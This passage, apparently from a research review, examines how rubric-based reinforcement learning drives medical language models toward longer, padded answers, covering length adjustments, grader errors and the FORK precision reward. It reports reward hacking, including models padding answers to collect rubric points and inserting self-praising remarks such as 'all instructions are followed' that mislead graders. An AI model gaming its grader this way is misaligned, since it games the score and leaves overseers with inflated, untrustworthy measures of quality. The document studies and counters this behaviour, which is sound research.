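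The graders may also have relied largely on their own idea of a good answer rather than on the criteria. When they ranked answers to 100 of the questions without criteria, they agreed with their earlier preference on 91.5% of pairs. This makes the result weaker evidence about rubrics with specific yes-or-no criteria, such as those in HealthBench, than about graders asked for a general impression.

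Ansari and colleagues describe more direct evidence of length bias from Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026). In one of their experiments, some graders gave long responses high scores even when the responses were paired with unrelated questions. Those scores can't be explained by longer responses meeting more of the relevant criteria, since an answer to a different question should meet almost none of them. However, the summary by Ansari and colleagues gives no figures and doesn't establish that a grader checking specific criteria would make the same mistake.

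The studies provide stronger evidence for a link between length and score than for any single explanation of it. When criteria are specific, much of the link probably exists because longer answers cover more of them. Grader bias toward length itself is a more plausible explanation when criteria are broad.

### OpenAI's adjustment for length

OpenAI addresses the link directly in HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test of 525 tasks that physicians wrote while using a chat assistant for clinicians. It changes each answer's score according to the number of characters:

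$$s_{\text{adjusted}}=s-c\,(\ell-2000)$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score on a scale where 1 is full marks, $\ell$ is the length of the final answer in characters, and $c$ is 0.0000294. An answer of 3,000 characters loses about 0.029, or 2.9 points out of 100. Zhao and colleagues, who based their own adjustment partly on this one, report that OpenAI estimated how score relates to length under different verbosity conditions.

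The formula raises the scores of answers shorter than 2,000 characters and lowers the scores of longer ones. For an answer of 1,000 characters, $\ell-2000$ is −1,000, so the length penalty is negative and subtracting it adds 0.029 to the score. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) instead describes a deduction for each character "beyond 2000", which suggests that shorter answers receive no adjustment.

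Dividing the value of a criterion by $c$ gives the number of extra characters at which the deduction cancels the gain. The table also uses the higher rate of 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original HealthBench.

| Share of the score gained | Break-even length at 0.0000294 | Break-even length at 0.0000784 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 340 characters | 130 characters |
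| 5% | 1,700 characters | 640 characters |
| 10% | 3,400 characters | 1,280 characters |

Meeting a criterion worth 5% of the score thus offsets the penalty for roughly 280 extra English words at the lower rate, or a little over 100 at the higher one. Few writers would need that many words to mention a drug interaction or advise a follow-up appointment.

The two cautions in the ibuprofen example take about 120 characters and add 0.2 to the score. The adjustment subtracts 0.0035 at the lower rate and 0.0094 at the higher one. Even a caution that usually gets no credit can raise the average adjusted score. The sentence about persistent symptoms, for example, is about 70 characters long. If the relevant criterion carries a tenth of the weight, including the sentence raises the average as long as it gets credit on slightly more than 2% of prompts at the lower rate, or just under 6% at the higher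 rate.

The adjustment therefore discourages long digressions far more than short stock warnings. It also counts every character equally, so it penalizes a needless preamble as much as a necessary explanation of the same length.

### A system shortened to suit the test

Cruz and Rey-Blanco show how a developer can respond to the adjustment. They work for TietAI, which built the medical system they tested. In one version, they told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut introductions and transitions but keep doses, thresholds and warning signs. Average length on the 525 tasks fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score given by GPT-5.4 rose from 0.6166 to 0.6272.

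The shorter answers may still have met fewer criteria. Under OpenAI's length adjustment, cutting 1,594 characters should raise the score by about 0.047, but it rose by only 0.011. If both reported scores include the adjustment, the score before adjustment must have fallen by about 0.036. Either the system dropped some useful content, or the grader had been giving the longer answers credit for their length.

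The rise is also smaller than the researchers' reported statistical uncertainty of about 0.023. For a second grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, they report a fall from 0.6771 to 0.6585 in the results table but describe the same change as a rise in a footnote.

Their results don't support a simple rule that shorter answers are better. Answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, those from 2,000 to 3,000 averaged 0.68, and those from 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 0.71. The researchers suggest that the short answers may have left out required facts. But the groups contain answers to different questions, so differences in difficulty could also have affected the scores.

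### When the adjustment changes the ranking

A comparison of four models shows how much the choice of score can matter. One is a 31-billion-parameter medical model that its developers built from Gemma-4-31B-IT, partly through rubric-based reinforcement learning. All four models answered without a separate reasoning stage, and GPT-5-mini graded their answers. Scores are out of 100. The lengths are calculated from the difference between the two scores on HealthBench Hard.

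| Model | Hard, unadjusted | Hard, adjusted | Approximate length on Hard | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | 41.87 | 25.25 | 4,100 characters | 50.20 | 43.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 1,700 characters | 62.36 | 59.08 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 2,800 characters | 67.94 | 57.76 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 22.95 | 18.50 | 2,600 characters | 37.92 | 34.17 |

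The medical model drops from first to third on HealthBench Hard after the length adjustment. GPT-5.6 Sol rises from second to first, gaining 2.62 points because its average answer is shorter than 2,000 characters. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Claude Opus 5.

Adjusting for length also shrinks the medical model's improvement over its starting model. On HealthBench Hard, where its answers are about 1,500 characters longer, the gain falls from 18.9 points to 6.8. On HealthBench Professional, where the adjustment deducts less for the same extra length, the gain falls from 12.3 points to 8.9. The medical model still outscores its starting model on both tests after the adjustment.

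Neither version of the score measures how much of the added text was padding. The unadjusted score doesn't penalize added text, and the adjusted score penalizes it even when it is useful. The change in length also can't be attributed to rubric rewards alone, because the developers trained the model on example answers and used other rewards.

Adjusting for length doesn't always cause such large changes. Zhao and colleagues applied their average rate of 0.058 per 1,000 characters to all ten models in their benchmark. The reference length was the median for each type of task, 1,151 characters for short scenarios and 1,730 for laboratory reports. The models' ranking stayed the same on the laboratory reports. On the short scenarios, Kimi-K3 moved into second place as its score rose from 0.442 to 0.456, while Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407. Because the researchers estimated the rate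 from only two models, they treat the adjusted scores as a check on the ranking and don't claim to have removed the influence of length.

### From finished answers to training

Because GRPO compares answers to the same question, the correlation within questions matters more for training than Lin's comparison across writers. That correlation may be weaker in training, though, because the answers in that study came from two models at several levels of effort, whereas a GRPO group contains repeated attempts by one model. Those attempts may differ less in length, or their lengths may be less related to quality.

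Training also changes the answers being graded, so a grader that agrees with physicians on a fixed set of answers may not stay accurate on answers selected for their high scores.

The prompted-length results have a similar limit. They show how many points a model gains on average when asked for more detail, and some of that detail earns nothing. A model trained on thousands of rubric scores can learn which additions earn the most points per character. A length deduction based on the average gain may then be too small to discourage those additions, even if it offsets the advantage of longer answers for models that have never trained against the rubric.

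## What happens to answers when the rubric score rises

To find out whether rubric training causes padding, researchers have to train a model on rubric scores and compare its answers before and after. The most detailed such experiment is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, which also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*. In reward hacking, training raises the score but moves answers away from the quality the score was meant to measure. This can happen because the grader credits criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric omits something readers want. The experiment measures these two causes separately.

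### Four training runs and a panel of graders

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science prompts from RubricHub. In each subject, they ran the training once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were the same, including 16 answers per prompt and a cap of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. Any difference between the two runs in a subject should therefore come from the grader or from chance, which is a real possibility with only one run per grader.

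Gunjal and colleagues used the weak grader to supply their training rewards, so its faults are also relevant to that earlier work.

A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as reference graders. On answers from the starting model, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority verdict about 92% of the time in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. It mostly erred by giving too much credit. In science, it wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%.

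The researchers also compared the graders with medical and science experts on roughly 3,200 verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, which averages a grader's performance on passes and on fails and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored between 79 and 82, the strong grader about 80, and the weak grader 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did, so when the two disagree, it isn't obvious which is right. The experts had marked answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so this check doesn't show how well the panel handles the much longer answers that rubric training produced.

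### How often new credit was undeserved

The exploitation rate measures how much of the model's apparent progress comes from grading errors. It considers only criteria that the training grader newly credits during a stretch of training, and asks how many of them the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{newly credited criteria that all three reference graders reject}}{\text{all newly credited criteria}}$$

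If the training grader starts crediting 100 more criteria and all three panel members reject 39 of them, the rate is 39%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count as an error if even one panel member accepts the criterion.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | no upward trend, within 15–28% | no upward trend, within 15–28% |

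By the end of the weak medical run, the panel unanimously rejected about two thirds of the newly credited criteria. When the researchers repeated this run with larger versions of the starting model (14 billion and 32 billion parameters), the rejection rate again began near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

The rate could rise even if the model isn't getting better at misleading the grader. Once the model has met most of the criteria it can meet, it makes fewer real gains, so a constant number of generous grading mistakes would make up a growing share of the remaining gains. However, other results also suggest a problem in the weak medical run. The panel's score for the model rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 halfway through and then slipped to 0.36, while the training grader's score kept rising. The model's score on HealthBench, which it hadn't trained on, rose from 0.214 to 0.293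 by step 200 but had lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

To see what the weak graders were missing, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write a one-sentence diagnosis of each wrongly credited criterion. A smaller model then sorted the diagnoses, which fell mainly into three groups. The table illustrates these groups with invented criteria for a question about giving ibuprofen to a feverish child.

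| Grading error | The criterion requires | The answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | The dose by weight and the maximum number of doses a day | Only the dose by weight |
| Treating something implied as stated | A warning against ibuprofen if the child is dehydrated | "Make sure your child drinks plenty of fluids" |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | Stomach bleeding named as a risk | "Ibuprofen can have side effects, such as nausea" |

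In each case, a sentence on roughly the right subject gets full marks. These errors make padding a more effective way to raise the score, because a vague addition doesn't have to match the rubric closely to count. They also weaken the incentive to be precise, since the exact warning about dehydration scores no higher than the remark about fluids. The diagnoses aren't fully independent, though, because GPT-5.4 was on the panel whose rejections defined the errors, so it was explaining why another grader had disagreed with it.

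### A stopping signal that needs no grader

If the training grader becomes less reliable during a run, its score is a poor guide to when training should stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose an alternative called the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), they put the rubric in the prompt and have the model write answers with the criteria in view. They then calculate how probable those same answers are under the model with and without the rubric:

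$$\text{gap}=\log\pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})-\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model at that checkpoint, $x$ is the question and $y$ is an answer written with the rubric in view. A small gap means that the model, given only the question, is already likely to write what it would write with the rubric. The gap should narrow while the model learns what good rubrics require, and stop narrowing when it starts to learn the grader's mistakes instead.

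In the weak medical runs, the gap was smallest at or near the checkpoint with the highest panel score. The two checkpoints were the same for the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, while for the 32-billion-parameter model the smallest gap came 75 steps earlier. Choosing a checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13% of panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing by the training grader's score. The gap is therefore an accurate signal, but even the worse method lost little on this measure.

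With the rubric in its prompt, the starting model scored 0.75 on the medical questions. Without the rubric it scored 0.25, and several hundred rounds of training with the weak grader never raised its score above 0.38. The starting model could evidently already write most of what the rubrics rewarded, but it lacked information about which items a particular question's rubric contained. Training can't supply that directly, so part of what the model learns is presumably which items to include in case they count.

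However, the gap can't detect padding. It is measured against the answer the model writes when given a checklist, and if the checklist rewards extra material, that answer will be padded. In the strong runs, the gap kept closing through the later stages of training, so by this measure training was still going well.

### The same judges, with and without the rubric

The strong medical run provides the most direct evidence on padding. The three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

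On 432 prompts, the verdicts with and without the rubric both had a clear majority winner. On 304 of these (70%), the trained model won with the rubric but lost when the graders judged overall quality without it. The opposite happened on only eight. Grading errors can't easily explain this reversal, because the same three models gave both sets of verdicts, and the study uses those models as its standard for identifying errors.

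In the rubric-free comparison, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities, then gave an overall rating. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They repeated the exercise with HealthBench questions.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
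| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The conciseness rating measures padding almost directly. On the judges' scale, 7 means every sentence is necessary, 4 means some unnecessary content or repetition, and 1 means extreme padding that buries the information. The starting model scored nearer the top of the scale, and the trained model scored well below the middle. None of the ratings measures how natural the wording is, so they provide no evidence about stilted phrasing.

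The "rubric-free" judges still had instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Before giving an overall rating, they also had to rate conciseness and relevance, both of which penalise padding. Judges with a less pointed prompt might have rated the trained model higher. The wording probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the conciseness rating fell by almost three points on a scale with a range of six, and all three judges gave the trained model a lower overall rating on average. But the 78.4% still depends partly on the researchers' instructions, and no human readers took part in the comparison.

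It is also unclear how much padding contributed to the preference for the starting model. The trained model's answers were longer and less accurate, so readers could have rejected them for their errors alone.

Quality fell with both graders, but more with the weak one. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The science run with the strong grader came closest to matching its starting model, but won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons.

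The decline was also milder on HealthBench, where the judges preferred the starting model's answers on about 57% of prompts, excluding ties. A likely reason is that the trained model's answers grew less there, to 1.7 times the length of the starting model's, compared with 2.8 times on the RubricHub prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced than RubricHub's, but that can't explain the smaller drop in these ratings, because the judges didn't see the rubrics and the model hadn't trained on them.

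### What the medical rubrics paid for

To find out why the rubrics favoured worse answers, the researchers used a language model to classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 medical prompts, about 26 per prompt. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence criteria 8.6%, and criteria that fitted neither group 1.1%. The table shows the weighted share of each type that the answers met before and after the strong medical run.

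| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 |
| Meets a standard of style or communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 |
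| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** | **+14.9** |
| Contains no errors, on checking | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** | **−2.0** |

Scores rose most on criteria for safety disclaimers, followed by criteria for mentioning a topic. A model can meet many criteria of both types with a stock sentence, but it has to know a specific fact to state it. We would expect this order if models learn to meet the easiest criteria first.

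Nearly half of the 13.5-point gain came from specific facts rather than boilerplate. Multiplying each type's improvement by its weight gives contributions of about 6.2 points for specific facts, 3.2 for lists of items and 2.9 for disclaimers. The trained model included more of the medical facts in the rubrics, and the higher completeness rating suggests that judges without the rubric noticed.

Rubrics contain more criteria for what an answer should include than for what it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because the facts an answer should include are easier to list than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The criteria for what to avoid are often narrow, such as a requirement not to invent eligibility rules for a treatment, so an answer can meet them and still be three times too long.

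Physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench. Presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight, a smaller share than in rubrics written by language models, and absence criteria carry 22.5%. The trained model's results still changed in the same direction, with the share of presence criteria it met rising from 40.6% to 49.3% while its result on absence criteria barely moved, from 71.2% to 70.9%. The imbalance is therefore not limited to rubrics written by language models, though it is greater in them.

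### Longer answers with more false claims

During the strong medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters (about 350 words) to 5,778 (about 950 words). Answers grew longer in all four runs, and they grew more with the weak grader.

| Training grader | Growth in medicine | Growth in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Strong | 2.8 times | 1.6 times |

Both causes of lengthening that studies of finished answers struggled to separate appear to contribute here. Replacing the weak grader with the strong one removed part of the growth, which suggests that grading errors caused some of it. But most of the growth in medicine remained with a grader that matches experts about as well as the panel does. The 2,000-token cap may have limited the length of answers, since an answer of 5,778 characters uses well over half of it.

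As the answers got longer, they made more factual claims, including more false ones. To see how errors related to the rubric score, the researchers followed the same prompts across eight checkpoints and compared each answer with the average for its prompt. Hard questions tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, so pooling all the answers would hide any tendency for errors to increase as the score on a given question rises.

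Measured this way, meeting more presence criteria correlated with longer answers (+0.53), more claims (+0.44) and more false claims (+0.20), but had almost no correlation with the error rate, the share of claims that were false (−0.01). Meeting more absence criteria did not correlate with length. On these figures, false claims increased mainly because the model made more claims overall, not because its claims became less reliable.

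This distinction helps to interpret the fall in the correctness rating. The judges rated correctness by counting errors, giving a 5 for one or two false claims and a 1 for five or more. An answer that doubles in length at the same error rate will therefore lose marks. That seems fair to a patient, for whom five false statements are worse than two, however much true material surrounds them. But it also means the extra text may have caused the falls in both correctness and conciseness.

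The correlations can't establish that the rubrics caused the growth. Comparing each answer with its prompt's average removes differences between questions but not trends common to the whole run. If length and coverage both rose steadily for unrelated reasons, they would still be correlated. The researchers, who describe their analysis as correlational, also did no run with a different balance of criteria or a different kind of reward. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later tested the cause by changing the reward. Its standard coverage run is also a partial replication, with the same starting model and RubricHub's medical data. The answers from that run won only 10.6% of comparisons with the starting model's.

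### A case where rubric training shortened answers

Rubric training can also shorten answers, as it did in *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, from the health technology company Optum AI, trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical rubrics. They grouped similar HealthBench criteria and condensed them into 29 general ones. For each prompt, a language model chose the relevant criteria, about 11.5 on average. An answer gained a point for each desirable criterion it met and lost a point for each undesirable one.

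| Model | Average length of final answer |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 683 tokens |
| Trained on five fixed, general criteria | 601 tokens |
| Trained on physicians' criteria for each prompt | 425 tokens |
| Trained on Health-SCORE | 364 tokens |

The shorter answers did not lower the benchmark score. On held-out HealthBench tasks, which GPT-4.1 graded against physicians' criteria, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.345 after Health-SCORE training and 0.278 after training on a single general instruction.

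The content of the Health-SCORE rubric may partly explain why answers got shorter. Under one criterion, an answer should not be "long, redundant, verbose", and under another, it should not invent clinical information. Every criterion counts equally, so when the selector includes the one on length, it counts as much as a criterion about diagnosis. But the rubric's content can't be the whole explanation, because training on physicians' criteria shortened answers almost as much without using the Health-SCORE list.

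The kind of task probably matters a great deal. Yang and colleagues used the health data tasks in HealthBench, which include summarising laboratory results and writing clinical notes. In their published example, a user describes a child's ear infection and asks for the details as a SOAP note, a standard record of what the patient reports, what the clinician observes, the assessment and the plan. The starting model added examination findings that nobody had reported, such as a bulging eardrum, along with advice on when to seek urgent care, and scored −0.25. The trained model arranged the supplied facts under the four headings, added nothing, and scored 0.82. Extra material is likely to be an error when the user has already provided the content, but it is more likely to earn a point on an open question such as whether to take ibuprofen with a cold.

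Health-SCORE training also puts the rubric in the model's prompt. The model then has less reason to add material in case it earns points, and it can follow the criterion about length directly. If the rubric was still in the prompt when the researchers measured the answers, some of the reduction may reflect that instruction rather than a lasting change in the model.

Health-SCORE also used much less training. All of its training and evaluation took about 30 GPU-hours, whereas a single run by Mahmoud and colleagues took about 580 (16 GPUs for a day and a half). With longer training, the Health-SCORE model might have learned to gain points by adding text. The choice of Qwen3 is a less convincing explanation, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that ordinary rubric training made a Qwen3 model's medical answers about four times as long.

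The comparison can't show which of these features kept the answers short, because they varied together. Physicians' criteria produced short answers here, so the task and the visible rubric look more important than the Health-SCORE list itself, but nobody has varied them one at a time. Yang and colleagues caution that short answers don't rule out gaming. A model could learn a short template that satisfies the grader, just as it could learn a long one, so they recommend checking answers for repeated wording as well as measuring length.

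## Experiments that change what the reward counts

Changing one part of the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same is a cleaner test than the Health-SCORE comparison. If the padding then disappears, that part helped cause it. If the padding stays, either that part didn't matter or the change was too weak.

### A rule against padding

The simplest change is to add a criterion that forbids the unwanted behaviour. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdvancedIF* while training Llama 4 Maverick at Meta to follow requests with many constraints on tone, format and length. In early runs, the model began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader into giving high scores. These self-praising remarks are stilted, and their link to rubric training is unusually clear because they do nothing for the reader.

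The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without "weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other requires that the last sentence isn't cut off. They report that this fully solved the problem. In their published example, a teacher wants up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The model trained with the extra criteria wrote only five jokes. The model trained without them followed each joke with a bracketed note on the instructions it satisfied, then claimed success again at the end. It also "revised" one joke, printed the whole set three times and started a fourth copy.

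These are examples, though, and the researchers give no rates. They also finetuned the grader on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with experts from 0.515 to 0.728 (F1, with a maximum of 1). They say the better grader helped reduce the same problem, so it isn't clear how much the two criteria reduced it on their own.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes a universal checklist item with a similar purpose. It bans excessive material and requires a tone that suits the request, whether professional, friendly, formal or neutral. Every checklist behind the main results includes this item, so those results can't show how much padding it prevented.

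Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions from RubricHub, once with the standard coverage reward and once with two criteria added to every rubric. The first requires every part of the answer to be needed, with nothing "repeated, padded, tangential, or included only to sound thorough". The second requires every claim to be correct. Answers averaged 2,432 characters before training, 9,195 after training with the standard reward, and 8,457 after training with the added criteria. The two criteria therefore prevented only about 11% of the growth in length.

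The true effect may be somewhat larger. At four or five characters per token, 9,195 characters is close to the run's limit of 2,000 tokens, so the limit probably shortened the standard answers. But an answer more than three times as long as the starting model's is still a poor result for a rule that explicitly bans padding.

### Why the rule worked in one case and failed in another

One difference is how much an answer loses by breaking the rule. He and colleagues give a reward of 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single line of self-praise can reduce the reward to 0. RubricHub's medical rubrics have about 26 criteria each, so one more criterion usually changes the score by a few per cent, and an answer can make up that loss with padding that meets two or three other criteria.

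The checklists fall somewhere in between. One published example is for a question about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service. Two of its five items reward concision and leaving out irrelevant information, and they are worth 150 of the 420 points. The universal item adds another 100 points, so 250 of 520 depend on relevance, concision or tone, a share that few medical rubrics approach.

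However, weight can't be the whole explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a test in which every medical rubric gained a criterion for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. The formula for the criterion's weight gave it between a sixth and a third of the total. Average length fell only from about 11,700 characters to 10,600, compared with 3,000 for the starting model.

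A yes-or-no rule also can't distinguish a little padding from a lot, however much weight it has. An answer with one wasted sentence fails the rule "every part is needed", and so does an answer with forty, so the rule doesn't penalize further padding once an answer has failed. If all 16 answers in a GRPO group contain some padding, they all fail, and the rule doesn't help rank them. Training removes self-praise more easily because many answers contain none.

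Graders also recognise padding less reliably than self-praise. Ryu and colleagues compared their training grader's verdicts with the majority verdicts of three frontier models. The correlation was 0.85 for overall preference between two answers and 0.72 for whether an answer met a criterion, but only 0.53 for whether a sentence was necessary. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger model reviewed a sample of the training grader's decisions to fail an answer on the added criterion. It judged 52% of these decisions unwarranted for the starting model's answers, and 67% for versions of them that differed only in having more detail.

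*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reflects the same difficulty in its instructions for writing rubrics, which warn against vague global criteria unless the writer turns them into concrete properties that a grader can judge one at a time. "No verbose self-evaluation" meets that standard much better than "every part is needed", though the standard is advice rather than a measured result.

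Two further runs tested whether the existing criteria just had the wrong weights. Ryu and colleagues had a language model increase the low weight of absence criteria in RubricHub's medical rubrics, but answers still averaged 9,106 characters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests. Answers grew slightly longer than under the standard reward. Low weight on absence criteria therefore doesn't explain the padding by itself, perhaps because the existing absence criteria are so narrow.

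### Scoring each sentence

Ryu and colleagues' own remedy, FORK, combines coverage with precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both needed and correct. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each. It discards greetings, headings and linking phrases.
2. The grader decides which sentences contribute to which criteria. Each criterion has one credit, which its sentences share equally, so three sentences that repeat the same warning get a third each. A sentence can collect credits from several criteria.
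3. The grader sets a threshold for that answer, and any sentence with enough credit counts as necessary.
4. In a separate check, the grader marks each sentence as factually correct or not.

If $P$ is precision and $R$ is coverage, also called recall, the reward is

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

With $\beta=1$, precision and coverage count equally, and a higher $\beta$ gives coverage more weight. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. Using a plain average instead lowered coverage from 32.5% to 26.2%, because high precision could make up for missing content.

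The rubric for the ibuprofen question gives the two-sentence answer a coverage of 0.8, and adding the two cautions raises this to 1. Suppose a third answer also explains that viruses cause colds, recommends rest, recommends fluids and says when ibuprofen first went on sale. All four additions are true, but none meets a criterion. The values in the table are for the case where every sentence that meets a criterion passes the threshold.

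| Answer | Sentences | Needed and correct | Precision | Coverage | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| With the two cautions | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| With the cautions and four more facts | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

The last two answers tie on coverage alone. FORK scores the eight-sentence answer well below the short one, but it still scores the answer with the cautions above the short one, because it counts a sentence as necessary if it helps to meet the rubric. FORK can therefore remove text that earns no points, but not padding that the rubric rewards. The credits also don't reflect the criteria's weights, so a line about reading the label can count as fully necessary.

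FORK also requires a speculative sentence to meet a criterion more often to be worth adding than OpenAI's length adjustment does. If half of an answer's ten sentences are needed and correct, and its coverage is 0.35, roughly where the trained models end up, its $F_1$ is 0.412. An extra sentence that meets no criterion lowers this to 0.395, while one that meets a criterion with a tenth of the weight raises it to 0.493. The sentence must therefore meet that criterion about one time in six to be worth adding. Under OpenAI's adjustment, the reminder about persistent symptoms needed to meet a criterion only 2% to 6% of the time. A reminder that meets a criterion on one prompt in ten would raise the average score under OpenAI's adjustment and lower it under FORK.

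When FORK splits an answer, it discards greetings and linking phrases before counting, so a stock opening like "Great question!" doesn't reduce precision. Training with FORK therefore doesn't directly discourage such openings.

### What the precision reward changed

Ryu and colleagues kept the data, starting model and training grader the same but varied the reward. The table shows results on the medical test questions, with GPT-5.4 as the reference grader. The win rate is the share of comparisons made without a rubric in which the trained model's answer beat the starting model's.

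| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | n/a | 2,432 |
| Standard coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage with new criteria added during training (OnlineRubrics) | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 8,736 |
| Coverage with two criteria against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| FORK, but asking the grader directly which sentences are needed | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
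| FORK ($\beta=1$) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The abstract gives 10.6% as the win rate under the original coverage reward, but the results table lists that figure for OnlineRubrics and 3.1% for the standard reward. FORK's advantage over standard training is therefore larger than the abstract suggests.

The most informative comparison is between the two variants in which the grader directly judges necessity and correctness. Adding those standards to a sum as two more items prevents 11% of the growth in length. Having the grader apply them to every sentence and including precision in the formula prevents 72%. The credit system raises this to 84%. The first two variants reward nearly the same qualities, so the difference between them comes mainly from how the reward is calculated.

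FORK with $\beta=1$ lowers coverage by about three points compared with the standard reward. With $\beta=1.25$, coverage is 35.8%, level with the standard reward, and answers are less than half as long. More than half of the text in the standard answers was therefore unnecessary even for meeting the rubric. The standard reward did not penalize this extra text, so training put little pressure on the model to leave it out.

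A published answer to someone with a seasonal cough is an example of that text. The model trained on coverage answers the question and signs off with "Stay well!" and the name Qwen. It then adds a note on emergencies, signs off again, and starts a more detailed version of the same answer. It lists the antihistamine cetirizine four times. In a mathematics example, the padding introduces an error into a complete solution. The model correctly calculates the work done by a force as 2π, then adds a verification step that wrongly implies the answer should be zero, though it keeps 2π as its answer.

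FORK doesn't make answers as concise as the starting model's. On the 7-point conciseness scale, the starting model scored 5.58, the standard model 1.14 and the FORK model 4.49. The FORK model still got a higher overall rating than the starting model (5.20 against 4.94), mainly because its answers were more complete and safer. The benefit in science was smaller, partly because there was less padding to remove. With $\beta=1.25$, average length fell from 4,453 characters to 3,038 and the win rate rose from 38.6% to 61.5%.

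Another run used a simpler reward, given whenever the training grader preferred the model's answer to the starting model's, taking coverage, necessity and correctness into account. This produced answers of 3,584 characters and a win rate of 65.4%, close to FORK's. But coverage reached only 27.5%, and the reward closely resembled the test, which also compares answers with the starting model's.

The win rates, unlike the length figures, depend heavily on the judge's instructions. The main comparison used the instructions from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which stress accuracy and concision and had produced the reversal between judging with and without the rubric. Ryu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with another prompt. One variant of FORK, whose precision criteria a grader wrote before training, averaged 6,748 characters per answer and had a win rate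 of 20.7% under the first prompt and 88.6% under the second. The researchers left the coverage rewards out of this check because they had done so badly in the main comparison. Since the FORK variant's long answers fared so differently under the two prompts, the standard model might also have looked much better under the second.

### Criteria that must hold together

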